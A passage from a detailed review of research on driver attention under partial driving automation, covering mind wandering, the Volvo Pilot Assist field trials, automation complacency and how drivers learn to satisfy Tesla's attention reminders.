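Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, found clearer signs of reduced attention. On a German test track, 30 people drove a Volkswagen Golf manually, supervised it as a Level 2 car, and sat in it as a Level 3 car, for about 17 minutes each. Their headphones played beeps and occasional unexpected sounds, such as laughter or a helicopter, and they were free to ignore all of them. Their brains responded less strongly to the unexpected sounds at both levels of automation than in manual driving. The same kind of response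 was also smaller in Baldwin's wandering drivers.

A weaker response could also come from concentrating hard on supervising the car, which, like mind wandering, would leave less attention for a helicopter noise. That explanation is plausible for Level 2, which the participants found about as demanding as manual driving. It works less well for Level 3, because they found it easier than manual driving but still responded less to the sounds. Figalová and colleagues suggest that people may have withdrawn their attention from their surroundings when the car was driving, but they did not ask participants what they were thinking. They also note that earlier laboratory experiments found the opposite, with weaker responses in manual than in automated driving.

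About seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, the car began to drift slowly out of its lane. The researchers had told the participants to supervise constantly and correct any failure, but six of the 30 did not detect the drift, and a safety driver in the passenger seat had to correct it. These six had no phone or other task to distract them. They may have been daydreaming or sleepy, or they may have believed that the person in the passenger seat would deal with any problem.

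### Whether phone use replaces wandering

Over a few seconds, using a phone probably reduces daydreaming, because reading a message takes attention that would otherwise be available for a daydream. Over a whole trip, both could increase, because boredom on a long, easy drive encourages both. A driver may also put the phone down and spend the next five minutes thinking about the message.

The Utah surveys fit neither pattern well. Over the weeks, the commuters reported doing more activities unrelated to driving, with average agreement rising from 2.60 to 3.25, while their reports of mind wandering stayed level. If the activities had replaced mind wandering, it should have fallen. But the question about activities covered much more than phones, and a small change could easily go unnoticed in 20 people's ratings on a five-point scale.

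If phone use mostly replaces daydreaming, some of the attention that a phone ban frees up will go to other thoughts instead of the road. A ban would still be worth having, because a daydreaming driver at least has the road in view and may notice a sudden movement, whereas a driver reading a phone may not see it at all. Researchers could measure how much attention a ban recovers by using thought probes on the same drivers with and without access to their phones. They would need to ask separately about thoughts prompted by the phone, or they would count a driver who is still composing a reply as mind wandering.

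### Why a camera that tracks the eyes can miss it

In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) had 29 people drive in a simulator while a voice sometimes asked them to add two-digit numbers. Drivers looked around less while working out an answer, similar to how they behave when deep in a phone conversation. The horizontal spread of their gaze averaged about 7 degrees during the sums and just over 8 degrees between them. A camera system that counts looking straight ahead as paying attention would therefore not warn a driver absorbed in arithmetic.

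A system that instead treated an unusually fixed gaze as a warning sign would have trouble distinguishing a preoccupied driver from one who was just using adaptive cruise control. Drivers in the same experiment also looked around less when they used cruise control, with an average gaze spread of 7.3 degrees with it on and 8.7 degrees with it off. Mental arithmetic is also an imperfect substitute for mind wandering, because the drivers were deliberately working on a problem they had been given.

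Gouraud and colleagues measured drone supervisors' eyes during actual mind wandering. The supervisors did not differ significantly between focused and wandering moments in how often they moved their eyes or how long they looked at each point. Their pupils averaged 3.93 millimetres across when they were focused and 3.75 when they had unrelated thoughts, but the measurements overlapped heavily. The researchers reported a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone comparing one focused moment with one wandering moment could pick the wandering one by its smaller pupil about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This would probably be less accurate on the road, because pupils also shrink in bright light and a car constantly passes in and out of shade.

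## How lapses grow as drivers come to trust the system

Most experiments on supervised automation last an hour or two, but people keep their cars for years. A driver who watches the road closely on the first day may stop doing so within a month, after seeing the car steer correctly round the same bends forty times. If that happens often, studies of new users underestimate how much experienced owners look away.

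In the Virginia research, owners who knew their cars did more non-driving tasks with their eyes and hands when the automation was on, while people borrowing a car mostly did not. This suggests that lapses grow with experience, but the owners and borrowers were different people in different cars, so experience is only one possible reason. A better method is to follow the same drivers for several weeks and see whether their behaviour changes.

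### The first Volvo trial and its correction

Between November 2016 and June 2017, IIHS and MIT's AgeLab lent a Volvo S90 to ten people from the Boston area for four weeks each. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous lane centering. Pilot Assist is a hands-on system, so if a sensor in the wheel detects no steering for too long, the car prompts the driver to steer. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers drove the Volvo as they would their own car.

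Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling a phone or the car's electronics, or had both hands off the wheel. IIHS published the first results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). After a month of using Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

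The researchers then found errors in how they had coded the Volvo video. They recoded all of it, and both figures went up. IIHS now gives more than 3 times for disengagement and 17 times for taking both hands off the wheel. The original announcement also covered ten people who drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only. The researchers dropped those drivers because they had not checked the Evoque video in the same way, so the corrected trial has ten drivers instead of 20.

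The correction itself seems to contain a mistake. It presents the 17 as an increase between the beginning and end of the month, but the 17 is almost certainly a comparison with manual driving, as was the 12 it replaced. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten drivers again in *Rinse and repeat* and reported both comparisons. In the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The odds with Pilot Assist were 9.55 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two.

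Both ratios are large, but they come from very little driving. The researchers analysed only clear video from motorways and similar roads at more than 25 mph. In that video, the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for 1.6 hours in the first fortnight and 1.0 hour in the second. They had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of that time in the first fortnight (about half a minute) and 6.2% in the second (just under four minutes). Those four minutes came from roughly 20 spells averaging 11 seconds, and one or two relaxed drivers could easily have produced most of them. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, and the one around 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

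Adaptive cruise control alone had no such effect. Reagan and colleagues reported that, as the month went on, drivers using it were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often. In the 2024 analysis, which also counted eating and grooming as distraction, the odds of distraction with cruise control were 0.73 times those in manual driving in the first two weeks and 0.60 times in the second two.

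This fits the results from the Virginia owners, who did clearly more secondary tasks only when the car was also steering. Having to steer may keep drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. But these ten drivers used cruise control alone for only 3.3 hours, and the Evoque drivers, who used it often, had originally seemed more likely to look at or pick up a phone when it was on. IIHS found no apparent errors in the Evoque data, so that result may well be right, but it has not had the same checks.

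### Three groups of drivers

The 2024 analysis reused the data from the original ten drivers (Group A) and added two new groups, who drove the same two cars. Group B's ten drivers took part between June 2017 and March 2018, and Group C's nine drivers took part between July 2018 and May 2019.

A driver counted as distracted when handling a phone, the centre screen or the steering-wheel controls, or when eating, drinking, grooming, reaching for something, reading or writing. The table shows how often drivers were distracted, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

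| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second fortnight | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |
| Distracted in manual driving | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |
| Odds ratio, Pilot Assist, second fortnight against first | 3.28 (0.96 to 11.2) | 4.37 (1.20 to 15.8) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.21) |
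| Odds ratio, Pilot Assist against manual, first fortnight | 0.51 (0.17 to 1.51) | 0.66 (0.26 to 1.70) | 2.25 (1.10 to 4.58) |
| Odds ratio, Pilot Assist against manual, second fortnight | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.76) | 3.32 (2.03 to 5.45) | 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59) |

Groups A and B behaved much as we would expect if drivers' trust grew with use. In the first fortnight, they were distracted less often with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving. For eating, grooming and similar tasks, the difference was statistically significant in both groups, so drivers seem to have been more careful while the system was unfamiliar. By the second fortnight, the share of Pilot Assist time they spent distracted had more than tripled. For Group A, the confidence interval just includes 1 (no change), so the increase could be due to chance.

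The two groups were distracted by different things. Group A typed on or handled a phone for 1.3% of Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight and 6.3% in the second. Group B did not do this at all in the second fortnight, but their eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.1% of the time to 24.0%. The odds ratio for that increase is nearly 24, but 24% of 0.6 hours is less than nine minutes. The spells averaged 22 seconds with a standard deviation of 59 seconds, so a few very long ones probably account for much of the total.

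Group C's drivers were distracted for nearly a third of their Pilot Assist time from the start, about twice as often as in manual driving, and that share hardly changed afterwards. Most of the difference came from phones and the car's controls, which took up 24.2% of Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight, compared with 7.7% of manual driving time. Over the whole month, the drivers held a phone for 9.0% of their driving time but manipulated it for only 0.5%.

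A few drivers may have been responsible for this too. The odds ratio for using electronics was 2.01, with an interval from 0.83 to 4.84. An interval that wide, despite 18 hours of Pilot Assist driving in the first fortnight, suggests that the nine drivers differed greatly.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but over the whole month this was true only of Group C. When each fortnight is weighted by its hours, Group A was distracted for about 11% of Pilot Assist time and 14% of manual driving, and Group B for about 11% and 12%. In the second fortnight, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist, although the difference was statistically significant only in Group B.

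### Why the third group started high

If trust builds up over weeks and lapses increase with it, Group C's drivers should have started out as careful as everyone else. There are several possible reasons why they did not, and one of them would be consistent with the idea of growing trust.

Trust may depend on hours of use rather than weeks. In the first fortnight, Group C's drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the analysed video, compared with about 10 minutes in Group A and 14 in Group B. Even over the whole month, drivers in A and B averaged less than 20 minutes. Group C's drivers could have passed that within a few days, become just as relaxed, and stayed that way, and a two-week average would not show the change. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) favour a similar explanation in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggesting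 that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may lead people to adapt sooner. Plotting each driver's distraction against their hours of use would test this.

Alternatively, Group C's drivers may have been different from the start. The researchers recruited Groups A and B from people who commuted five days a week with at least half an hour of motorway driving each way. For Group C, they required at least 100 miles of motorway driving a week. They also used Volvo's own material to teach Groups A and B mostly about where the system works and what its limits are, while Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it before trying it themselves. Hearing how useful the system is from someone clearly comfortable using it may have led Group C to trust it from the first day.

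The software also changed. A June 2017 update kept the lane centering on where it used to drop out, such as past exits without lane lines. A smoother system could encourage more trust, but Group B also had this update and used Pilot Assist for 3.0 hours, not much more than Group A's 2.6. A July 2018 update made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Only Group C had it, and they were the most distracted group, so it did not keep their attention on the road. With so many differences between groups of nine or ten people, Reagan and colleagues say they could not separate the causes without much more data.

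Drivers also used the automation less over time, which counts against the trust explanation because people who trust a system more would normally be expected to use it more. After allowing for differences between the groups, the odds of having either cruise control or Pilot Assist on were 10% lower in the second fortnight. In Group C, use of Pilot Assist fell from 44% of driving time to 24%.

This decline could also raise average distraction even if no driver's behaviour changed. In an invented example, ten drivers each use the system for an hour in the first fortnight. Five cautious drivers are distracted for 2% of the hour and five relaxed drivers for 20%, so the average is 11%. If four of the cautious drivers then stop using the system because they dislike it, and the other six carry on as before, the average rises to 17%.

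Reagan and colleagues think the results of the first trial were probably exaggerated because some drivers tried the system cautiously and then gave it up. Their statistical model allowed for repeated observations of the same driver, but this probably does not remove the exaggeration altogether. The drivers who kept using the system may well have trusted it more than those who gave up. If so, trust matters because it differed between drivers rather than because it grew.

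### Automation complacency

The NTSB linked the Tempe driver's distraction to automation complacency, which means checking a system poorly because it seldom fails. The idea came from aviation, where *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

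After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation performed poorly, so a steady record may be enough to cause complacency even when it isn't a good one, because people have no reason to revise their opinion of the machine.

But when people only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey likewise conclude that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They add that it affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

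In the aircraft simulator, the experimenters gave participants other work to do, whereas a Level 2 driver on a motorway only has to watch the road. Any competing task is usually one that the driver adds, such as reading a message. Complacency and phone use could therefore reinforce each other, because a driver who expects no trouble picks up the phone, and using it takes attention away from the checks that would have revealed trouble.

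The experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, so it is only indirect evidence that people miss failures more often when failures are rare. There is a simple reason to expect this, though, which applies even to a sensible person. Suppose a driver glances up at the road every *T* seconds, and each glance costs a small effort, *k*. Failures start at random, at an average rate of *λ* per second, and each second of delay in noticing one does an amount of harm, *h*. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half the gap between glances. The total cost of glancing and of late noticing is then

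cost per second = *k* / *T* + *λhT* / 2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k* / *λh*).

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best gap between glances becomes ten times longer, so a driver who used to glance up every two seconds would now do so every 20. If the driver must notice a failure within 1.5 seconds to avoid a crash, the share of failures noticed too late rises from a quarter to more than nine in ten.

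The driver in this example is still safer overall, because the driver used to miss 25 of 100 failures and now will probably miss the only one. So a high rate of missed failures does not by itself prove that better automation has made driving more dangerous. The model is also far too lenient for a real Level 2 car, whose driver has agreed to watch the road all the time.

The calculation depends on knowing *λ*, the rate of failures. A driver who believes the car fails 100 times less often than it does will leave gaps ten times too long. The drone supervisors showed no such complacency, but even their better autopilot failed often enough for them to learn its failure rate, and car owners have far fewer chances to learn theirs.

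### What 73 uneventful trips can teach a driver

If a dangerous failure has probability *p* on each trip, and trips are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for 73 trips, the number of times the Tempe safety driver had completed her loop. It illustrates how people learn from experience and does not describe how her car performed on those runs.

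| True rate of dangerous failures | Chance of seeing none in 73 trips | Uneventful trips needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 trips | 2% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 trips | 48% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 93% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 99% | About 30,000 |

The last column uses the usual 95% standard, so a driver can rule out a failure rate if it would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. After 73 trips without a failure, the driver can rule out only rates above roughly 4%, or one trip in 25. (Dividing three by the number of trips gives approximately this limit.) The driver has learned very little, because a car that failed dangerously once in 25 trips would be extremely unsafe.

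Drivers can learn from experience that a system is terrible, but experience is almost useless for telling a fairly good system from an excellent one. Suppose a driver begins by thinking it equally likely that the car fails once in 1,000 trips or once in 10,000. After 73 trips without a failure, the driver should think the better rate about 52% likely, up from 50%. Most people would feel much more confident than that. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year would need six years without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and by then the manufacturer would probably have changed the software several times.

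Talking to other owners is of limited help in judging how often the system fails. If 1,000 people each make 73 trips in cars that fail once in 1,000 trips, there will be about 73 failures, but about 930 of the owners will not have seen one. Nearly everyone a prospective buyer asks will honestly say that the car has never done anything dangerous.

A driver who is looking at a phone misses some of the car's smaller mistakes, such as drifting towards a lane line and correcting itself, and so remembers the system performing better than it did. Cars also fairly often alert the driver to take back control when there is no danger, as Super Cruise did about once every 21 miles. A driver who has dealt calmly with 50 such alerts may come to expect one before every failure. But the system gives no alert for failures it does not detect, and these are the ones that most need a supervisor.

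### Boredom, habit and what the car tolerates

Drivers' trust changes over a month with a new car, but so do other things that could cause the same rise in distraction.

Boredom probably does not explain these increases, though it may well explain lapses late in a three-hour drive. It should build up during a long drive and be gone by the next morning, so it would not by itself make the third week worse than the first. The Boston drivers' trips were also short, with an average of 13 minutes of motorway driving in the analysed video. The Utah commuters did not report growing boredom either. Among the 20 who completed all four surveys, average agreement that they got bored and sleepy with the automation on was 2.25 out of 5 at both the start and the end of the six to eight weeks, according to Strayer and colleagues. When the commuters returned the cars, 28% agreed that the automation had made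 travelling boring, while 52% disagreed.

More evidence supports habit as an explanation. People who have just borrowed an expensive car with cameras in it are likely to behave well for a few days, then relax as they stop thinking about the cameras and learn where the buttons are. If so, distraction should also grow in manual driving, and it did in two of the three Boston groups. The odds of being distracted while driving manually were 1.39 times as high in the second fortnight for Group A and 1.53 times as high for Group C. In Group A, the odds of manipulating a phone while driving manually rose about fourfold, though the share of time spent doing so rose only from 0.3% to 1.7%.

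The change in manual driving gives a rough way to allow for habit. Dividing the odds ratio for Pilot Assist by the odds ratio for manual driving shows how much more distraction grew with the automation on:

- Group A: 3.28 / 1.39 ≈ 2.4
- Group B: 4.37 / 0.87 ≈ 5.0
- Group C: 0.91 / 1.53 ≈ 0.6

Habit can therefore explain some of Group A's increase but none of Group B's, since Group B became slightly less distracted in manual driving. In Group C, the gap between Pilot Assist and manual driving narrowed because drivers became more distracted in manual driving but stayed about as distracted with Pilot Assist. All three results have wide margins of error.

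The Utah commuters also did more secondary tasks as the weeks passed, and Strayer and colleagues found no sign that the increase depended on whether the automation was on. Texting was rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, which looks more like people getting used to a camera than gradually coming to trust the car. The Utah study included days without automation, so it allowed a much stronger comparison with manual driving than the Boston trials did. Its result is a serious reason to doubt that trust in automation explains most of the change in drivers' behavior over the first two months.

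Drivers also learn what the car will let them do, and they can learn this without coming to trust its driving. A person can discover that nothing happens for ten seconds after letting go of the wheel without forming any opinion of how well the car steers. Group A's spells with both hands off the wheel lasted 5.4 seconds on average in the first fortnight and 11.1 seconds in the second, perhaps because the drivers were finding out how long they could wait. Group C, whose cars had more insistent warnings, averaged about four seconds throughout. Volvo's representatives told the researchers that they would expect the updates to shorten these spells.

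Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time, even as their distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled. The car checked that their hands were on the wheel but not where they were looking. In a separate trial with Teslas, described by IIHS, drivers learned to respond to attention reminders before the warnings escalated.

Attention warnings also became more frequent over the weeks in Utah. If the commuters had only been learning to meet the car's attention requirements, warnings should have become rarer. Strayer and colleagues suggest that the drivers' monitoring was becoming more relaxed. The drivers may also have learned that a nudge of the wheel clears most warnings, and so stopped trying to prevent them.

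Changing how the car monitors drivers would help to show whether they look away because they trust the system or because the car lets them. Drivers who trust the lane centering should still want to look away under stricter monitoring, although it might stop them. Those who look away only because the car doesn't check should stop as soon as it does, and start again if the checks are removed. A researcher could lend drivers a car for a month and switch a camera-based reminder on and off at random, without changing the steering software. The Volvo updates were a crude version of this experiment, but the drivers, the training and the steering software changed as well.

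### Trust and attention measured in the same drivers

The Boston drivers filled in surveys about their attitudes to technology at the beginning and end of the month, but the published analysis relates their distraction only to the week of the study and to whether the automation was on. So when IIHS attributed the change to growing trust, it was inferring trust from the behaviour it was trying to explain. Testing this explanation requires measuring trust separately from distraction.

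In the Utah project, trust and reported activities unrelated to driving both rose over the weeks, while reported mind wandering stayed level. Two other changes in the same surveys are hard to reconcile. Commuters' average agreement that using the automation without watching it closely made them uncomfortable fell from 3.70 to 3.30. But their agreement that they were totally focused on the road and on driving safely rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.10. Both changes were statistically significant.

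The commuters may have felt they needed less monitoring to stay focused, or they may have wanted to make a good impression on the researchers. It is also hard for drivers to notice that they have become complacent. Whatever the reason, the surveys do not describe people who simply stopped paying attention as their trust grew.

Average trust and average time spent on other activities could also have risen in different people. If trust makes drivers do other things, the commuters whose trust grew most should also have reported the largest increase in other activities. Strayer and colleagues had the ratings to check this but did not report the result. They did find that the trust people expressed before their first drive did not predict how they said they had behaved by the end. Its correlation was 0.07 with being able to do more unrelated activities, 0.00 with mind wandering and 0.10 with being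 comfortable handing over control.

The researchers found this very surprising, because recent work had assumed that people need to trust driving automation before they will use it. Earlier studies had also found that people who saw a system as trustworthy, useful and safe were less engaged and slower to take over. But the test was weak. With 30 people, a measured correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. The commuters also gave the rating before they had ever used Level 2 automation, so it measured their expectations and not the trust that comes from watching a car steer itself over several weeks.

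Drivers' opinion of the technology's usefulness before driving was a slightly better guide, correlating at 0.35 with doing more unrelated activities. That narrowly missed statistical significance, and it was one of 44 correlations the researchers calculated in this set, some of which would look strong by chance. Still, it is plausible that people do other things in a car more because they wanted the automation for that purpose than because they have judged it to be reliable.

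Strayer and colleagues describe an earlier on-road study by Cooley and colleagues in which beginners took their first drive in a Tesla Model 3 on a quiet, mostly straight motorway. Afterwards, they said that the automation had made them more relaxed and less anxious, but they did not report paying less attention or doing other things more. Drivers seem to feel at ease with the system almost at once, while any change in their behaviour seems to take longer or need a more familiar road. Boston's Groups A and B roughly followed this pattern, but Group C did not.

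Some drivers blame trust for their own behaviour. In *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), one driver makes the admission in the title and adds that they use the system "too liberally". Such accounts show that a person can recognise overtrust without changing their behaviour. They are less useful for estimating how common overtrust is, because a driver asked to explain a bad habit is likely to give the first respectable reason that comes to mind.

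Drivers' stated trust may also differ from how they act. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) report in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* that the two kinds of measure diverged in a driving simulator. If the same is true on the road, a driver could give a car the same rating every week while looking up less and less often. Questionnaires would then underestimate how much trust matters. Defining trust by how seldom the driver looks up would avoid that problem, but trust could then no longer explain that behavior.

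Drivers may also bring more trust to a new car than they used to. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 US drivers came to trust systems such as Level 2 more and to see them as safer, although malfunction remained their most common concern. The Boston drivers had all finished by May 2019, so someone who borrowed the same Volvo today might skip the two careful weeks that Groups A and B began with. A trial that looked only for a rise in distraction over the month would then miss distraction that was there from the start.

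## How drivers learn to satisfy attention reminders

Production cars check for behaviour that usually goes with attention, such as keeping a hand on the wheel or facing the road, because they cannot measure attention itself. They warn the driver when that behaviour stops. Carmakers intend these reminders to bring the driver's mind back to the road, but a driver can stop one just by touching the wheel or facing forward, depending on what the car checks.

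### From the first reminder to the lockout

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sensors that carmakers use to monitor drivers. Some cars measure torque, the small turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel, and others have a wheel that senses touch. Some track the driver's head or eyes with a camera, alone or alongside a wheel sensor. A torque sensor registers nothing unless the wheel moves, so it can miss a hand resting still on the rim.

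When the sign of attention has been missing for long enough, the car shows a first reminder, often a silent one. Designers start gently because a sudden alarm is annoying and could startle the driver into swerving or braking hard. If the driver does not respond, the car adds sounds or vibrations, which can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Some cars eventually slow down, and a few of those also place an emergency call. Some then lock the driver out of the automation for a set time or until the next trip. With most systems, the driver can cancel the sequence at any point by taking control.

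This process limits how long each lapse lasts, but it has much less effect on how much of the trip the driver spends on something else. Suppose the car warns after *W* seconds without a response, the driver takes *r* seconds to answer, and then pays attention for *a* seconds before looking down again. Then

share of time paying attention = *a* / (*W* + *r* + *a*).

In a hypothetical case, a car waits 30 seconds before reminding an inattentive driver, who responds three seconds later and then watches the road for two. The driver is attentive for 2 of every 35 seconds, or about 6% of the time. Halving the wait to 15 seconds cuts each lapse from 33 seconds to 18, but the driver is still attentive only 10% of the time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might leave drivers fewer openings for other activities. In this example, earlier reminders would mostly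 shorten the lapses, which is useful but does not get the driver to supervise the car.

### Fourteen first-time Autopilot users

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and MIT, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a torque sensor on the steering wheel. The car also had a camera facing the driver, but Tesla did not yet use it for this.

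The table shows Autopilot's warnings and how long each stage lasted, on average, in the sequences that escalated.

| Stage | What the driver saw and heard | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| First reminder | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, flashing blue light, and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly; no sound | 13.2 seconds |
| Second warning | Red icon, faster flashing, one short tone | 3.0 seconds |
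| Final warnings | Two short tones, then a continuous tone and a large red icon; the car slows and locks the driver out for the rest of the trip | 8.9 seconds |

A driver who ignored every reminder had about 25 seconds from the first one to the end of the sequence. At 70 mph, a car travels nearly half a mile in that time. For more than half of those seconds, the only alert was a silent display in the centre of the dashboard, which a driver looking at their lap could miss.

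The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 warnings escalated past the first stage, and 16 reached a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

Four of the 14 people were locked out, which is a lot for a last resort, and Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts or none. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, roughly 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had refused to restart, and the four lockouts make that figure easier to believe.

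The drivers' behaviour changed considerably over the month.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first reminder | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First reminders became 26% more frequent and escalations 64% less frequent. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in first reminders runs from 15% to 38%, but it is probably too narrow because the statistical model accounted for differences in how many reminders drivers got, but not in how much drivers changed. The average driver got 276 warnings, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few drivers must have received a large share of them.

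### Warnings with a hand already on the wheel

Among the month's first reminders for which coders could see the driver's hands, 52% began when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, as Tesla asks. IIHS explains that these drivers were apparently not moving the wheel enough for the sensor to detect.

The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts in which the coders could see the driver's hands. Some drivers may have ignored the instruction because they thought they were already following it. But one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this pattern may reflect that person more than Autopilot users in general.

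Reminders rose by 26% overall, but those that began with both hands off the wheel became 3.6 times as common, going from about 52 per 1,000 miles in the first week (20% of 262) to about 189 in the fourth (57% of 331). Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell by about a third, and their share of the total fell from 80% to 43%. These figures are rough because coders could not see the hands in every clip, but the direction of the change is clear.

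A torque sensor may encourage drivers to nudge the wheel when reminded instead of keeping a hand on it. A driver who keeps a hand on the wheel and still gets a reminder every few miles has little reason to leave it there. An occasional nudge takes less effort than constantly resting a hand on the wheel, and only the nudge stops the reminder.

### Shorter lapses or faster answers

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". The figures support this for the longest lapses, since drivers let fewer warnings escalate each week and lockouts fell from nine to four, then two, then one. A driver who looks away often but briefly, like the invented driver Anna, is safer than one who looks away for the same total time in a few long stretches.

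Drivers left warnings unanswered more often in the fourth week than in the first, but for less time on each occasion, so the total time hardly changed. Multiplying the estimated rates by the estimated lengths gives about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, draws a less favourable lesson. He says that if a car trains people to think that paying attention "means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that. The best evidence for his view comes from drivers' behaviour just after a first reminder ended.

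| Share of time | Ten seconds before | During the reminder | Ten seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road, windows or mirrors | 77% | 56% | 74% |
| Looking at the central display | 12% | 32% | Not reported |
| Both hands off the wheel | 48% | 40% | 35% |

After the reminder, drivers had their hands off the wheel less often, which is the behaviour the car measured. Watching the road matters more, but drivers did this slightly less after the reminder than before it. The time they spent on non-driving activities fell only from 26% to 23%. During the reminder itself, they looked at the road much less because they had to read the display. The average reminder lasted three seconds, so they watched the road for about 0.6 seconds less each time.

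Drivers also got faster at returning to what they had been doing. In 37% of the clips, they took both hands off the wheel within ten seconds of the warning ending, and by the fourth week they did so about a second sooner than in the first. Putting a hand on the wheel took 2.8 seconds in both weeks, so the reminders probably became shorter because drivers had learned which movement would cancel them. They usually nudged the wheel, but in 14% of cases they turned a scroll dial on it, which also worked.

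In the clips around first reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share they spent on non-driving activities was nine points higher. The share they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by nine points, while the share they spent looking at the car's display fell by eight. They seem to have looked at something else instead of the display, and the time they spent watching the road cannot have changed much.

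The researchers coded video only around the warnings, which makes these increases harder to interpret. As drivers learn to avoid warnings while holding the wheel, a larger share of the remaining warnings will come when they have let go. Behaviour around warnings could then look worse even if behaviour over the whole trip had not changed. This could have exaggerated the rise in other activities, but it cannot be the full explanation, since warnings with both hands off also became far more common per mile.

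The trial also had no cars without reminders. Drivers might have let go of the wheel even more by the fourth week if reminders had not interrupted them. In the Volvo trials, which used a different reminder system, distraction also grew in two of the three groups.

The evidence is too weak to support Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that slowdowns and lockouts are effective deterrents. It consists of 16 events, most of them from one person, who may simply have learned to answer sooner. Three of the four locked-out drivers also tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds on one occasion. They may not have read or understood the message. The researchers' other suggestion is more promising. A car could take account of how many warnings a driver has already had on a trip, so that it would no longer treat the twentieth warning in an hour like the first.

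### Tesla moves from the wheel to the camera

Tesla has since changed what it measures, at least in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers on city streets as well as motorways, stops at traffic lights and follows a route to a destination, but despite its name it is a Level 2 system. In 2024, Tesla announced in release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, that monitoring would rely primarily on the cabin camera.

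*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S manual, describes the newer reminder system. If the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, the car displays a warning until the driver looks back. If the camera detects a handheld device, the car reminds the driver to pay attention. The car prompts the driver to nudge the wheel only when the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms clearly.

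A driver who ignores the escalating warnings loses the system for the rest of the trip. Tesla calls this a strikeout and suspends the driver's access for a week after five of them. It cancels a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so the suspension affects only drivers who strike out repeatedly within a short period.

Some cars check attention differently. A separate edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, for Model S cars in which the driver starts the system by pulling a stalk, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. These cars accept a slight turn of the wheel or the press of a button as proof, and suspend the driver's use of the system after three strikeouts. Two people who both say they use FSD may therefore be learning to satisfy different sensors.

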